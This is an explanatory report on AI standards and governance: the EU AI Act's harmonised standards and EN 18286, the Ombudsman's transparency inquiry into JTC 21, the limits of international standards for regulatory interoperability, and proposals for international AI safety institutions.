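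British support concentrates on skills. The Hub offered training and forums before its site closed. BSI's *Practical progress with AI* (2025) describes its work for small firms under BridgeAI, the UK's AI adoption programme. BSI provides webinars, training and a standards community with more than 400 members. This help mainly covers using standards and managing AI. It can help a firm write better comments, but it doesn't pay for the hours that a committee seat requires.

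### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in the EU's institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish the affiliations of the experts writing harmonised standards, require consultants to disclose their clients, and make minutes and working documents public. It also wanted better representation for societal interests. It modelled these demands on the Commission's rules for its own expert groups.

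The Commission replied that those rules would not suit a standards committee. Members of expert groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude companies that sell AI systems. It also said it had no documents showing who employs JTC 21's members, because the committee's online platform records only the national body that appointed each expert. It argued that disclosing minutes and drafts would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards.

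In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The Commission argued that a standard becomes part of EU law only once the Official Journal cites it, so the judgment didn't cover documents from before then. In April 2026 the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, pointed out that the court had taken no position on agendas, minutes and lists of participants. In her letter, in the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), she asked for a meeting about what the Commission could legally require.

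Anjinho closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them and was working to increase civil society's participation. Anjinho called for more transparency in a series of non-binding suggestions.

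Under the Commission's reasoning, EN 18286 became part of EU law when the Official Journal cited it in October 2026, so the public interest in disclosure now applies to its text. Under the same reasoning, the minutes and earlier drafts, the documents that could show who asked for which clause, remain closed.

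## How far standards can bring countries' rules closer together

A company that sells the same AI system in several countries has to satisfy several sets of rules. International standards could reduce this work through regulatory convergence or regulatory interoperability. Convergence means the rules become more alike, for instance because one country copies another's definition of a high-risk system. Interoperability means the rules stay different, but a company can reuse its evidence of compliance with one set to help satisfy another.

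Two governments could pass identical laws and still each require tests by their own approved laboratories, so a company would pay for testing twice. They could also accept the same test report while keeping quite different laws. *Interoperability in AI Safety Governance* (Chin, Raho and colleagues, 2025), a report for the United Nations University, describes legal interoperability as a "third way" between fragmentation and harmonisation. It also lists harmonisation among the ways to achieve interoperability, which is confusing because countries that have fully harmonised their rules have no differences left to bridge.

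### The argument, step by step

The case for standards mostly rests on interoperability. An article in The European Files, a policy magazine, argues that close work between the European standards bodies and ISO and IEC avoids duplication and lowers barriers to trade. Spelled out, the argument has three steps:

1. Two jurisdictions set different legal duties for the same kind of system.
2. Regulators in both accept one standard as evidence that a company has met those duties.
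3. The company follows the standard once and uses the same records in both places.

The first step causes problems if the duties conflict. American employers often check hiring tools against the four-fifths rule, which treats a selection rate below 80% of the most favoured group's rate as a possible sign of discrimination. Suppose CV-sorting software selects 50 of every 100 men and 41 of every 100 women. The women's rate is 82% of the men's, so the software passes. But British equality law has no 80% threshold, so the same result could still lead to a discrimination claim. One expert went further in an interview for Roberts and Ziosi's *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, saying that a standard built on the four-fifths rule would be illegal to deploy in the UK.

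Regulators can also reject the standard. World Trade Organization rules encourage countries to base their technical regulations on international standards, but allow exceptions where a standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate policy goal. Roberts and Ziosi say these exceptions are broad and lead countries' rules to diverge in practice.

Even if both regulators accept the standard, it may cover only part of what they require. Suppose one country requires 20 checks and the other 25, and the standard covers 15 that appear on both lists. A company that treats the countries separately does 45 checks. With the shared standard it does 30, a third fewer, but 15 of those are checks that only one country requires. If either regulator accepts results only from its own approved laboratories, the saving disappears.

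### ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act

The EU's AI Act is a good test of the argument because ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, their standard for AI management systems, before the Act became law. European drafters prefer to rely on international standards where they can, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, but in this case they couldn't. According to Danish Standards' *questions from the webinar*, a set of written answers for companies, a "homegrown" European standard will give a presumption of conformity with the Act instead of ISO/IEC 42001.

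The main obstacle is that ISO and the AI Act define risk differently. ISO 31000, ISO's general standard on risk management, defines it as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. The AI Act defines it as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, and its rules for high-risk systems address harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

These definitions can lead a company to different decisions. Suppose its CV-sorting software wrongly rejects 200 disabled applicants a year. The company estimates a 1% annual chance of losing a lawsuit that would cost it £100,000, an expected loss of £1,000 a year. Fixing the fault would cost £20,000. If the company looks only at its own finances, it won't fix the software. Under the AI Act, it has to start from the harm to the 200 applicants.

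A company can make fair treatment of applicants one of its own objectives, and ISO/IEC 42001 requires organisations to assess how their AI systems affect individuals and society. But the standard leaves organisations more freedom to decide how much the interests of the people affected count, and a regulator enforcing the AI Act can't rely on each company to make the right choice.

*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief by researchers at the Commission's Joint Research Centre, identifies two further gaps. Existing international standards tend to cover the organisation, whereas the Act regulates the product, from its first design to its use after sale. Documents that contain only guidance also can't support a presumption of conformity, so ISO/IEC 23894, the international guidance on managing AI risk, couldn't do so even if its aims matched the Act's.

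How much the Europeans could reuse depended on the subject. The JRC researchers went through the requested standards one by one, and their assessment included these areas:

| Area | International material | What European drafters had to add |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | ISO/IEC standards with different aims and definitions | A process for finding and reducing harm to people |
| Transparency | A planned ISO/IEC taxonomy, possibly a solid foundation | Specific requirements for the information companies provide |
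| Cybersecurity | Some controls from the ISO/IEC 27000 family | Protection against attacks specific to AI, such as poisoned training data |
| Quality management | Some relevant clauses in ISO/IEC 42001 | A focus on the product and on the Act's risks |
| Conformity assessment | ISO's general principles and guidance | Procedures adapted to high-risk AI |

The mismatch is therefore widest on risk management, which the other requirements depend on. A company can't choose suitable data checks for the AI Act, for example, until it knows which harms to people it is trying to prevent.

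CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286, the European quality management standard, on 12 July 2026, and it took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It supports Article 17 of the EU AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. The two bodies announced in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) that the standard "changes everything", but it covers only one of the ten areas the Commission asked for.

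A company that already follows ISO/IEC 42001 can reuse some of its procedures and records to meet EN 18286, but it has to fill the gaps itself. Adam Leon Smith explains in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that the draft contained notes for such companies and an annex that mapped its structure to the international standard. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate creates no presumption of conformity under the Act, so there is very little legal interoperability between the two standards.

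The European standard could itself become the shared one. BSI sells it in the UK as *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026), so a British company can use the same text at home and in the EU, although it gains a legal presumption only in the EU. Observers from Canada and Japan attended JTC 21's May 2025 plenary in Stavanger, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). Their attendance shows interest but doesn't commit either country to accepting the results. Roberts and Ziosi say it is unclear whether companies will follow the EU's AI standards outside the EU, as they have followed many other European rules.

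At a press conference on 24 November 2026, Fan Kefeng of the China Electronics Standardization Institute said that EU bodies had adopted an international standard on data quality whose drafting China had led. TMTPost's *市场监管总局：中国牵头制定的人工智能数据质量国际标准被欧盟采纳* reports that Fan called it an important technical reference for assessing compliance in the EU. But European bodies can adopt an international standard without the Commission citing it in the Official Journal, and in October EN 18286 was still the only AI standard that gave companies a presumption of conformity. Fan's account is evidence that Chinese experts can shape documents Europeans use, but it doesn't show that Chinese and European rules have converged.

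### Fifty interviews with standards experts

In 2025, two Oxford researchers, Roberts and Ziosi, published the most detailed evidence on what international standards can do for advanced AI. They interviewed 50 experts about one difficult case, fairness and bias in large language models. Because standards writers have an interest in their own institutions, the researchers also interviewed people in government and business who use standards, and people who work for rival organisations. One interviewee said that to some standards writers "everything looks like a nail that needs to be hammered by the ISO".

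The interviewees generally agreed that international standards could play some part in making language models fairer. They thought that the established standards bodies had strong reputations among governments and industry, robust procedures and a record of producing standards that mattered. SC 42 had also grown to 45 participating and 25 observing countries, which gives its work a wider base than any one government's rules. But the interviewees also described four problems:

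- Few companies adopt international AI standards. ISO/IEC 42001 is an exception, but elsewhere companies face a confusing number of overlapping documents from standards bodies, industry groups and government institutes.
- Fairness involves choices about values, and standards committees are used to settling disagreements on technical grounds. One ISO/IEC report deals with bias by treating it as a special case of inaccuracy.
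- Civil society, small firms and countries in the Global South struggle to take part. Some leading AI developers, including OpenAI, were also largely absent.
- ISO projects take 18, 24 or 36 months, during which developers may release several generations of models.

Bringing more people into standards committees can make them work even more slowly. Some interviewees said that newcomers who couldn't attend consistently had reopened questions the committee had almost agreed on. That doesn't justify excluding them, but a country that wants broader committees should expect slower standards unless it also pays people to attend regularly.

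Language models make fairness harder to standardise for technical reasons too. A tester can check whether software that screens CVs accepts some groups more often than others. But a chatbot produces text for many purposes, and a stereotype in its answers may harm people even when there is no decision for a tester to count. Developers also update their models often, so a certificate might soon lose its value.

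Roberts and Ziosi conclude that bodies such as ISO should concentrate on "trailing-edge" problems, which are established and on which experts largely agree. ISO could write a standard that requires a developer to test a model for bias, record the results and act on them. Faster organisations would then supply the "leading-edge" details, such as which test to run this year. Roberts and Ziosi cite MLCommons, an engineering consortium that develops safety benchmarks, and want ISO to form closer partnerships with groups like it.

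This division of labour would let ISO revise its standards less often, but it leaves part of the interoperability problem outside those standards. Many countries can accept a standard that just requires testing for bias, because it commits them to very little. If Britain and Japan then choose different tests, the developer has to run both. Agreeing on the tests would save the developer more work, but those details change fastest.

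Fairness is probably one of the hardest cases for international standards. Countries may find it easier to agree on how a system should log errors, because that depends less on their discrimination laws. Roberts and Ziosi say their case is not meant to represent every area. No public dataset shows which companies use which standards, so the interviews record what insiders believe about adoption.

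### The UK, South Korea, China and Singapore

Chin and colleagues approached the question by comparing the governments of the UK, South Korea, China and Singapore on self-driving vehicles, education and the movement of data across borders. A research lead for each country gathered material, and the project used a common framework covering objectives, regulators, ethical principles, binding measures, more targeted frameworks, technical standards and main risks.

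They see a growing international consensus for governance based on evidence and outcomes as well as broad principles, and closer alignment with emerging global standards. But they also describe fragmented regulations, weak global coordination and too little involvement from the Global South. They recommend avoiding duplicate standards, creating a global benchmark for AI safety and security, and making countries' liability rules for self-driving vehicles more alike, among other measures. The liability proposal would require countries' laws to converge, but a common benchmark could help even if their laws remain different.

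Chin and colleagues point out that even shared vocabulary has limits, because countries interpret words such as "privacy" and "security" differently. One solution they propose is to standardise disclosure. A developer would describe how it designed, built and deployed a system, and each institution considering the system would judge that description against its own principles.

An international standard could likewise specify how the company behind the CV-sorting software should calculate and report selection rates, without setting a pass mark. An American employer could apply the four-fifths rule to the result, and a British regulator could apply equality law. The company would then have to measure only once, but each country would still decide for itself what is fair. The company might still have to change the product for one of the markets, so a common test report would reduce its paperwork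 more than its legal obligations.

A comparison of frameworks can identify where such agreements might work, but to find out whether they do, researchers would have to follow a company as it submits the same evidence to two regulators. The comparison also leaves out the EU and the United States. The Chinese AI company SenseTime funded the report, and the research lead for China works at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. Both facts are relevant to a report that recommends closer cooperation with China, though neither makes the findings wrong.

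### What an international AI safety institute could do

Countries that want to agree on tests need somewhere to develop them. In 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed an international body for superintelligence, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, soon supported the idea. By March 2024, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), the search for a single institution had faded because the problems and the organisations involved were too varied.

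In *The potential functions of an international institution for AI safety*, Leone de Castris and Thomas (2024) argued that the frameworks of bodies such as the OECD, the G7 and UNESCO were important first steps, but did not meet the need for permanent international processes to identify and assess potentially harmful AI capabilities. To work out what an institution could do to fill this gap, they studied international bodies that deal with safety in neighbouring policy areas, as well as the new AI safety institutes in the UK and the US.

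They sorted the possible functions into three groups:

- technical research and cooperation;
- safeguards and evaluations;
- support for policymaking and governance.

Leone de Castris and Thomas stress that creating a new international body is "not the only way forward". They treat institutions as modular, meaning that governments can consider each function separately and see which tools they already have. For example, though the chapter does not propose this, a network of national institutes could develop a test for dangerous capabilities and SC 42 could write the standard for reporting its results, without a treaty to create a new agency.

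Governments that divide the work among existing bodies avoid long negotiations over a new one, but someone still has to coordinate those bodies. Otherwise, the testers and the standards committee could give a company different definitions of a dangerous capability. Even after governments list the functions needed, they still have to decide who pays, which countries belong and what happens if a developer refuses access to its model.

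Ho and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, had also begun with functions, but they grouped them into four possible institutions:

- a Commission on Frontier AI, to build expert agreement on opportunities and risks;
- an Advanced AI Governance Organization, to set international standards, help countries apply them and possibly monitor compliance;
- a Frontier AI Collaborative, to widen access to advanced AI;
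- an AI Safety Project, to bring leading researchers and engineers together on safety.

The two schemes overlap most on research. For standards, the biggest difference is Ho and colleagues' Governance Organization, which could both write rules and check whether countries follow them. ISO has no such power over governments. Ho and colleagues also propose a separate institution to provide access to advanced AI, but access is not one of the three headings in the chapter by Leone de Castris and Thomas. Countries without leading AI companies might see little reason to accept safety standards set elsewhere unless they get something in return, and access is an obvious thing to offer.

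These are two of many schemes. LawAI's literature review, *International AI Institutions*, sorts the proposals into seven models. Fort argues more narrowly in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) that national AI safety institutes are well placed to help set international standards. Fort cites earlier work which found that international AI standards had concentrated on market efficiency and ethical concerns, leaving room for more work on the safety of the most advanced models. Participants at an Oxford workshop also suggested standards work as one possible role for the institutes, as Ziosi, Dennis and colleagues (2024) report in *AISIs' Roles in Domestic and International Governance*.

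Fort's approach would be quicker to try than a new international organisation, because the institutes already exist and employ people who test advanced models. But in SC 42 an institute would have to work through its national standards body, like any company or university.

### The institutes since 2024

The AI safety institutes formed their own network before any new global body appeared. Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, launched it at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. Its initial members were the US, the UK, the EU, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France, Kenya and Australia, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a preview of their technical experts' first meeting in San Francisco that November. China was not on the list, although it takes part in SC 42. A test that the network agrees on would therefore need support from outside the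 network to become a worldwide standard.

Both institutes that Leone de Castris and Thomas studied changed their names in 2025. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February, and the US Commerce Department turned its own into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June. Roberts and Ziosi found that relations between the institutes and the formal standards bodies still appeared weak that year. MLCommons, by contrast, already had a liaison to the ISO/IEC AI committees.

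On 30 November 2026, the UK Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that Andy Burnham would use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a broader agreement among governments, called the "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Shared principles on these subjects would be a form of convergence. The independent checks would also need technical standards, because an inspector in one country can rely on another's results only if they know how the other inspector tested the system.
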